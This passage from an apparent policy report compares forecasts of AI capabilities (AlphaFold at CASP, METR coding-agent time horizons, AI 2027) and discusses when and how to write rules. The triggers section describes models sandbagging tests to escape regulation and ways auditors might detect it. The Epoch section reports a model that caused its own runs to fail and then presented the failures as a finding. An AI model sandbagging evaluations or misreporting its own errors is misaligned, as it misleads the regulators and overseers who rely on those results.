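| 2016 | About 40 | Gained more in two years than in the previous ten |
| 2018 | Just under 60 | Gain since 2014 double that of 2004 to 2014 |
| 2020 | 87.0 | About 92 |

Scores on the hardest targets stopped rising around 2002, as did scores over all targets. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median score over all targets at 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002, where it stayed until AlphaFold.

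In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and scored above 90 on about two thirds of them. Other teams had also improved, but they beat it on only four targets. Its median on the hardest targets was 87.0, so whether the capability arrived in 2020 depends on which proteins the written test covers. Part of the shortfall on the hardest targets may come from errors in the laboratory structures used for scoring. Laboratories tend to have poorer data on the hardest proteins, and for one low-scoring target the predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

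### What a straight line would have predicted

A forecaster in 2016 could have extrapolated the trend in winning scores on the hardest targets to estimate when they would reach 90. AlQuraishi calculated that AlphaFold's gain of about 18 points in 2018 was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The earlier pace was therefore about 10 points per contest, which puts the 2012 score near 20. These figures are rounded, so the dates below are rough.

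| Forecast made after | Pace extended | First contest with a score of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2002 to 2016 (20 points in seven contests) | 2052 |
| 2016 | 2012 to 2016 (10 points per contest) | 2026 |
| 2018 | 2012 to 2018 (about 13 points per contest) | 2024 |
| 2018 | 2016 to 2018 (18 points per contest) | 2022 |

Even the fastest line gave a date one contest too late. Lowering the pass mark to 87, the score AlphaFold 2 got, changes only the first date, which becomes 2050. Converting the scores to log-odds would have changed the last date to 2024.

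The flat years caused the most error in a forecast made in 2016. Including them moves the date by 26 years, and a forecaster could not have told from the winning scores alone whether to include them. A better clue came from a side event at CASP, in which teams predict which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein. The accuracy of the best methods stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, then rose to nearly 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018. A forecaster who followed this measure would have had two years' warning of the 2018 rise in winning scores, but no warning of the larger jump in 2020, because contact accuracy did not improve between 2018 and 2020.

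### What specialists expected

AlQuraishi published the clearest dated forecast in December 2018. He wrote that if the new trend continued, the problem might count as solved in two contests, or four years, with an average score of about 85. He saw no real reason to expect this without new conceptual breakthroughs, and suspected that some people had left the meeting too optimistic, since the entry of a company like DeepMind into the field was a one-time event.

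In 2020 some readers credited him with having predicted the result, but he firmly denied it. He had expected predictions to get the overall shape right by 2022, but had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of about 80. He recalled the late-2020s forecast afterward and had never published it, though he had little reason to invent a forecast that made him look wrong. By his account, the second-best team in 2020 performed about as well as he had expected of the field.

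Other predictions were harder to score. The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) noted that the score had risen from 40 to about 58 and that only about two more gains of that size remained before 100, which implies 2022 or soon after. In 2008, CASP's organisers had added a category for refining predictions with simulated physics because they thought that methods based on data alone could not reach atomic accuracy. They now say the 2020 results suggest this was wrong, but their belief was about methods and included no date.

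DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan saying that the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted." He said this afterwards and gave no names or dates.

No survey from before 2018 seems to have asked structural biologists for a date, and none of these statements includes a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the experts or measure their calibration. The claim that "experts missed it" rests mainly on one well-informed specialist, whose public forecast was two years too late and whose private one was perhaps seven or more years too late. His public forecast was no worse than the fastest straight line, but it would still fail Fye and colleagues' test, which allows a four-year forecast to miss by only about 14 months. However, CASP reports only every two years, so a forecast for 2022 could only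 be exactly right or at least two years off.

### Why it could arrive quickly

CASP gave every team the same public target, and its openness helped methods spread. DeepMind built its 2018 system on ideas that academic groups had developed through the contest. By 2020 several of those groups had built better systems, although DeepMind did not publish the full details of its 2018 system until many months after that year's meeting.

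DeepMind also had plenty of data. It trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on large databases of sequences. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents can now predict structures reasonably well when they are allowed to search databases like these, but do much worse when they are not.

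Once the laboratory result exists, a computer can quickly check a prediction by comparing two sets of coordinates. A self-driving company, by contrast, must test its cars over millions of miles to show that they are safe. Training AlphaFold 2 took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which DeepMind called a relatively modest amount of computing.

DeepMind needed no licence to run the system, and a wrong prediction on a computer injures nobody. In July 2022, 20 months after the contest, DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. Waymo's taxis have spread far more slowly, partly because a company has to buy and maintain each new taxi, whereas copying a file is almost free.

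These advantages explain why the capability could spread quickly after a method worked, but not why it arrived in 2020, because the contest, the archive and the easy checking all existed during the decade when scores barely rose. The main change was in the methods. Teams began to use deep learning, and for 2020 DeepMind replaced much of its own earlier design so that the network produced the three-dimensional shape directly, instead of predicting distances from which a separate program built the shape. DeepMind's team was also larger than a typical academic group. CASP's organisers think that the other competitors together probably had far more people and computing power, but that these were split among many small rival groups. A forecaster could not have predicted either change by extending past scores, but the entry of a well-funded laboratory in 2018 was public and might have justified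 assigning more probability to early dates.

### What "solved" left out

CASP's organisers called the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". But even for these, AlphaFold 2 usually relies on the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein doesn't need in order to fold, and it predicts the final shape without showing how the protein gets there. According to The Decoder, CASP co-founder Moult called the idea that the contest had become unnecessary "exactly the wrong way round". The organisers also added harder tasks.

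Prediction of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved next. Progress had been small in 2020, but in 2022, after teams adapted AlphaFold's methods, accuracy on the contact points between chains almost doubled. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, put the typical score for these contacts in the 2024 contest at about 0.8 out of 1. That was only slightly better than in 2022, and easier test cases may account for some of the gain. Antibodies bound to their targets remain difficult to predict, and even the most successful team on them in 2024 did poorly on three of the eight cases.

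The 2026 contest ended in Rome in November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and chooses among their results. The rankings don't show how close the team's predictions came to the experimental structures.

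Predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve, except for very large proteins, which are still difficult. The best scores hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because laboratory error now limits them. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer system, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 on single proteins.

Molecules that change shape are much harder to predict, and many proteins must change shape to work. Of ten such targets in 2024, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate. AlQuraishi argued in 2020 that the remaining tasks were a matter of engineering, with two exceptions: predicting the process of folding, which he was sure still needed new science, and predicting a protein's several shapes, which he thought might. Results so far on both complexes and shape-changing proteins fit his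 view.

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, shows how much structure prediction depends on data. Almost every RNA prediction made without a template in 2024 was poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The organisers think the most likely reason is the small number of known structures. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

Drug discovery also depends on predicting where a small molecule will sit on a protein and how tightly it will bind. In a 2024 prediction contest, AlphaFold 3 placed molecules with a median error of just over 1 ångström, which the organisers judged good enough for a working chemist in about half the cases. Nearly all the tests used well-known drug targets, and a separate study found much worse results on new ones. The contestants' rankings of molecules by binding strength had a correlation of only 0.42 with the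 true order, which means they picked the tighter binder of two molecules about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions got no better when the organisers gave everyone the laboratory structures and asked them to try again, so more accurate structures would not have fixed the problem.

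## Coding agents

Coding agents have no test as stable as the one for protein structure prediction, which has used much the same contest and score since the 1990s. METR's well-known measure of coding agents ran short of hard tasks within a year of its publication in March 2025, so the newest results are based partly on different tasks from those behind the forecasts.

A coding agent is a program that takes a software task described in ordinary words, then reads files, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails, without a person directing each step. Earlier tools only suggested the next few lines. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Coding agents are therefore already sold and widely used, and forecasters now disagree about how big a task they can finish and how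 much time they save.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers proposed the time horizon in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks. Some tasks came from RE-Bench and from HCAST, a larger collection, and 66 were new and shorter. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve that relates the human time for a task to the model's chance of success:

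log-odds of success = β × log₂(*h* / *t*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds of success are zero, a 50% chance. An 80% chance means log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than *h* by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio is 5.5, which makes β about 0.57. Each time a task doubles in length, GPT-5's odds of finishing it fall by about 43%, so it succeeds roughly 36% of the time on a task of four and a half hours. Task lengths are measured in human working time, and the agent may take much less time or much more.

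In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that the model could do some tasks that take experts hours, but was reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. Over the previous six years the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

The human completion times are less certain than the chart suggests. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task, and where nobody succeeded it uses an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower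 them by a factor of 2.3.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which all of 2025's progress took place.

METR's curve also treats every doubling in task length as an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth before 2025 was easy for this reason, which is a reason to distrust the seven-month trend as a guide to later growth. Growth then sped up on the longer, harder tasks.

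### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasters at first expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that he had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He calculated that the horizon's doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was faster than before but without any very large jumps.

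Forecast errors then shifted from overestimating progress to underestimating it. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but by Todd's account AI reached that level in April. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the panel's median implied one doubling in more than eight months, slower than even the old seven-month trend. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October that seemed on track.

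Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, made one of the more careful forecasts in January 2026. At the time, the longest tasks an AI agent could complete with 50% success were ones that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than that trend, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

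Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured. She knew the 12-hour estimate was noisy. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the test suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, of which the model could solve 14 at least some of the time.

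METR built longer tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on them, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's January median was therefore close, and her March correction now looks like the larger error. At that rate, the record would be about 35 hours at the end of December, still within her original range.

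The two METR figures are hard to reconcile. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and then doubled every 3.6 months, it should have been near 70 hours by November. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the February interval, gives 30 hours. So the February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. Scores for the same models on both sets of tasks could distinguish between these explanations.

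### What the doubling time does to a date

Suppose that in March 2025 an official wanted to predict how long a task AI could handle by November 2026, 20 months later. Starting from one hour and doubling every seven months gives 2^(20/7), or about seven hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is nearly four times that. In August 2025, the official could have predicted about 25 hours by starting from GPT-5's result and using Greenblatt's doubling time of 135 days. The old doubling time of 210 days would have given about 11 hours.

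The change of tasks weakens these comparisons, because 27 hours on the new set may not equal 27 hours on the old one. More of the long tasks have estimated lengths, because people rarely do very long tasks just so that METR can time them. If the estimates are too long, the horizon is too high. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make their times too short and the horizon too low. The public data aren't enough to test this. Biased task times could change the horizon's doubling time as well as its level.

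The next forecast has the same uncertainty. A task that takes one person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. The table shows when agents would reach 160 hours at each of the two rates, counting from 20 November 2026.

| Assumption | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours is correct | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times longer | April 2027 | September 2027 |
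| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 80% success wanted, with GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons | May 2028 | October 2029 |

The wait is about nine months at the faster rate and eighteen at the slower one. The bottom row is the better starting point for a regulator who cares about reliable agents. It adds nine months at the faster rate and seventeen at the slower one.

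Cotra doubts that the 160-hour mark will mean much. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, but a year-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. If that holds for AI, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on software projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. A colleague suggests measuring how long a team of people would need, which would grow more slowly than the hours one person would need.

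### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its coding and then its research during 2027. The scenario includes dated numbers, so its authors graded it by comparing how fast each quantity had actually moved with the pace in the scenario.

In early 2026 they estimated that quantitative progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

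Coding was one of the areas where progress fell short of the scenario. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Three AI Futures Project staff also took the 2025 survey by Binksmith and colleagues and finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. The project reports that each did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress.

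The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error that made progress on time horizons look slower than forecast, when it was roughly on pace with the underlying model. The 80% time horizon had progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory of the model.

AI Futures Project gave 70% to 90% in August 2026, up from 65%. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, since the new grading leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. AI Futures Project would expect an "Automated Coder" in mid-2027 at 75% of the speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

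The scenario's path then gets much steeper, and its central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from three hours in April would take a doubling every month and a half. If GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons still held, November's 80% figure would be only about five hours. The scenario describes a company's internal models and METR tests public ones, but at the measured pace a lead of a few months could not explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

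The *AI 2027* scenario looks more accurate on the speed of AI research, where it predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November report on Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. Mowshowitz reads this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But if AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it sped up progress by between 1.5 and 2 times, so it seems safer to say that progress is roughly on schedule.

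### Which forecasts were early or late

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028, to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. By early 2026, as Cotra notes, agents had written a C compiler and a web browser. These had flaws, but they would take a person weeks or months to write, and a payment site is a smaller job. On RE-Bench's machine learning problems, the best AI score had passed the human expert's by the end of 2025. The two survey milestones were therefore probably met about two years early, though no public test shows exactly when.

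In the table, "too early" means that the forecast date came before the event, and "too late" that it came after.

| Forecast | What happened | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 researcher survey: payment site and fine-tuning by 2028 | Probably possible by early 2026 | Too late |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5%, and 80.9% at the end of 2025 | Too early |
| Greenblatt: perhaps 8 hours at 50% by August 2025 | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Too early by about six months |
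| Expert panel: 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | Too late by about eight months |
| Cotra, January: 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November, on new tasks | Nearly right |
| Cotra, March: over 100 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November, on new tasks | Probably too early |
| *AI 2027*: 120 hours at 80% by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in April | Almost certainly too early |
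| Automated Coder in mid-2027 | Not due yet | Hard to decide even then |

The last row is hard to decide because it depends on whether a leading AI company would choose the agents over all its engineers, and no company is likely to face that choice.

### Whether agents save time

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

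Later results were better. AI Futures Project's August update cites METR estimates of a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2 times. It adds that METR considers these too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff gave much higher figures, rising from 1.25 times in autumn 2025 to 4 times in April 2026. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable because the first covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and the trial showed how badly developers can judge their own speed.

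These disagreements affect the forecasts. AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast the Automated Coder's arrival from the speed-up, using the simple assumption that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches about 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, assumes a speed-up of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling every five months. Reaching 20 then takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Starting instead from METR's 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from Anthropic's 4 gives September 2027. Uncertainty about how much agents help today is enough to produce this 20-month range.

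Long horizons on test tasks also overstate what agents do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would trail the projections by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, so assuming a fixed lag is too optimistic. The comparison infers horizons from a general index of AI ability, which is less direct than METR's measurements.

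METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems that a computer can mark, such as most coding tasks, but it is much harder to train one this way to choose a research direction.

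In the most practical test, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standard for employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

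In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A forecast based on that index would have given both models about the same date for doing Epoch's work.

AI can still become able to do a task quite suddenly. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the October tests because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and the staff now partly automate that step.

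## Writing the rule: dates, triggers and reviews

An official who has a probability distribution for when coding agents or kitchen robots will arrive still has to pick a day to start writing the rule. The right day depends on the distribution, how long the rule takes to make, and how much worse a late rule would be than an early one.

### From a distribution to a starting date

Suppose that every month in which a rule is in force before the capability arrives costs society *a*, through paperwork and through products that nobody builds. Every month in which the capability exists without the rule costs *l*. Let *F* be the probability that the capability arrives before the rule is ready. Delaying the rule by one more month saves *a* if the capability still hasn't arrived, which has a probability of 1 − *F*, and costs *l* if it has, which has a probability of *F*. The delay is worthwhile while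 *a*(1 − *F*) exceeds *lF*, so the best readiness date is the one at which the two are equal:

*F* = *a* / (*a* + *l*).

If a month of being late is nine times as bad as a month of being early, *F* is 10%, and the rule should be ready at the 10th percentile of the arrival distribution. Subtracting the lead time from that date gives the date to begin work on the rule.

The table does this for the two invented forecasts of a kitchen robot, one wide and one narrow, assuming a three-year lead time.

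| Cost of a late month | Chance of arrival when the rule is ready | Wide forecast: ready by, begin by | Narrow forecast: ready by, begin by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times an early month | 10% | End of 2027, end of 2024 | End of 2029, end of 2026 |
| Same as an early month | 50% | End of 2030, end of 2027 | End of 2030, end of 2027 |
| A ninth of an early month | 90% | End of 2040, end of 2037 | End of 2031, end of 2028 |

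In the top row, the uncertainty of the forecast is a reason to begin two years sooner, though people often treat it as a reason to wait. It favours waiting only when early rules are worse than late ones. The wide forecast also leaves much more room for disagreement. Two officials who both accept it, but weigh the downsides of early and late rules differently, could pick readiness dates 13 years apart.

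Both forecasts date from the start of 2027. In the top row, the official should begin now under the narrow forecast and should have begun two years ago under the wide one. If the official begins now, the rule will be ready at the start of 2030, and the wide forecast gives a 40% chance that the robot will exist by then. Under that forecast, having the rule ready a month earlier has a 40% chance of saving 9*a* and a 60% chance of costing *a*, an expected gain of 3*a*. The official should therefore be willing to spend up to three times the monthly cost of a premature rule to cut the first month from the lead time. Each further month cut gains less, until the lead time is one year and further cuts gain nothing.

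The formula assumes that costs build up evenly. If most of the harm comes soon after arrival, the rule should be ready before the date the formula gives. The formula also relies on the early tail of the distribution, which forecasters of AI have often placed too late.

The loss from being early depends on whether the finished rule binds anyone. A dormant rule wastes little beyond the time of the people who wrote it. If that loss is a tenth of *a*, the best *F* falls from 10% to about 1%, and the official should get the rule ready as soon as possible under almost any forecast.

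### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example of a long lead time. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed part of the Act.

| Part of the AI Act | Date in the 2024 law | Date now | Time since the proposal |
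|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal during the negotiations, so its lead time was shorter, at two years and eight months counted from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

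The postponement was due to late preparations and had nothing to do with when any capability would arrive. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, which the Commission had ordered from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards. Several governments were also late in setting up enforcement authorities.

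Changing the date also took time. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. Another week of delay would have bound companies to rules that legislators had already agreed to postpone.

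Measured from when the Act entered into force, the wait for the standalone high-risk rules grew from 24 months to 40, an overrun of 67%, which is worse than the median nuclear project's. Officials who use the formula therefore also need a distribution for their own lead time. Suppose the kitchen robot rule is equally likely to take three years or five. On the narrow forecast, officials would have to begin in about spring 2025 to keep the chance of lateness at 10%, some eight months earlier than if they assumed four years. Planning around the four-year average ignores the five-year case, which accounts for most of the risk of being late.

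The US Congress has yet to pass any law of this kind. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House of Representatives by 17 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills on the most advanced models that members had put forward by December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

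Eighteen months is short by European standards, but at METR's November pace the time horizon of public coding agents would double five times in that period, to about 860 hours, or more than five months of one person's work. Even at the older, slower pace it would reach 160 hours. The 18 months would also start only when the president signed the bill.

### Fixed dates, and rules chosen by expected duration

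Legislators have used four designs to cope with an uncertain arrival date, and the designs differ in what the regulator has to predict.

| Design | Example | What the regulator must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Arrival, several years ahead, and its own speed |
| Content chosen by expected duration | US quotas for cellulosic biofuel | Arrival, each time it sets the content |
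| Trigger | AI Act's threshold for training compute | How far AI will advance between the trigger and the rule taking effect |
| Power with a sunset or review | Three-year limit on state AI laws in a 2026 draft bill | Whether anything urgent will happen before the clause ends |

A fixed date is the easiest rule to understand. Companies know when they must comply, and nobody has to measure anything. But the date doesn't adjust when the technology speeds up, just as California's early quotas for electric cars didn't adjust when the technology was slow. A fixed date can also give companies a reason to release products before it arrives. Under the postponed EU rules, a company that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. The 16-month postponement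 gave companies that much longer to bring exempt products to market.

Postponing a rule does not change its content either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a law scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the EU only gained time. If she is right, a better forecast of when capabilities will arrive would not have helped, because the problem lies in the requirements and would return with them in December 2027.

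No AI law seems to be a pure example of the second design, duration-contingent regulation. The biofuel quotas come close, because the EPA set them each year from its own forecast. The design lets a rule's content follow the evidence, but it also moves the political fight to the forecast. Bans on regulation also depend on a forecast, though people rarely notice. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and those who voted for it were in effect forecasting that nothing requiring a state law would arrive before 2035. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

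### Triggers

A trigger brings a rule into force when a measured event happens, whatever the date, so the regulator can write the rule long in advance with little downside. In practice, the event is usually reaching a set amount of computing power, a particular test result or a threshold that a company has set for itself.

Compute is the only one of these that a developer can know before the model exists. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. But compute is only a proxy for capability. In *A Moving Target*, a policy essay from July 2025, Leicht describes how developers began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count that. He adds that the most advanced models would by then have been hard to classify under SB 1047, a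 vetoed Californian bill.

Test results measure capability more directly, but a regulator learns of them late. Suppose officials want controls in place before agents can do 160-hour tasks. If finding out takes three months and activating the rule takes six, the trigger must be set at the level agents will reach nine months earlier. If the length of task agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, that level is 28 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the level is about 66 hours. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so on the faster trend they would be about to reach the trigger. A rule with a trigger still needs a forecast, but one that covers months instead of years.

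The delay is longer if testers see only public models, because companies use new models internally first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law, therefore proposes giving auditors access to test results on internal models.

Leading benchmarks also saturate, often after about two years, while a rule may have to wait ten for its trigger. AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many tests, some of them private. Someone must still decide which new tests to add, and that decision could move the score across the threshold. A backstop date is a simpler protection. If no accepted test exists by that date, the rule takes effect anyway, so a company gains nothing by letting the test become outdated.

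The hardest problem is that the regulated firm often supplies the test result, and may be free to drop the test, as OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating. Firms normally want high scores for advertising, but a trigger gives them a reason to want low ones. Leicht warns that developers could make a model underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. In 2025 he thought no test was good enough to base a law on. The alternative, in his view, is a vague condition such as an expert panel's judgement, which leaves companies unsure of their legal position.

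AI Futures Project is more hopeful. It thinks auditors could expose sandbagging by training a model further on the tested skill and seeing whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. This seems plausible, but it requires outsiders with deep access to the company, so the law must create that access before the trigger can work. Of the three American bills, the SAFE AI Act would provide access by placing government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations.

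Leicht's dilemma between gameable tests and vague panels also looks less severe if a rule uses both. A test score could start a review, and a named panel would then have, say, 60 days to decide whether the rule applies. If the panel missed its deadline, the rule would apply. The panel could also open a review without a test score, so a company that gamed the test could still face one.

His political objection is harder to answer. A legislator who passes a conditional rule gets little credit for it, because nothing happens for some time and perhaps nothing ever will.

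### Sunsets and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, and a review clause requires someone to reassess it. Both limit the burden of a rule written for a capability that never arrives, because the rule would otherwise stay in force indefinitely.

A rule with a fixed expiry date can stay the same while AI changes a great deal. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have stopped states from enforcing certain AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At the current pace of coding agents, three years is enough for ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, though that pace may not last. The clause would have run for the full three years even if AI had changed beyond recognition in the first. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves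 stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills.

The EU has an example of a review that worked. Its AI Act requires officials to keep the list of banned practices under review. After the Act passed, apps that make fake nude images of real people spread widely, and the 2026 amendment added a ban on them. Legislators signed it in July and the ban applied from 2 December, less than five months later. The list, penalties and authorities already existed, which helped.

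A review also gives a rule's opponents a chance to weaken it, as happened to California's electric car quotas. A regulator could reduce this risk by tying the review to a published forecast or test, so that anyone arguing for a change has to explain why the evidence supports it.

### Testing duration-contingent regulation

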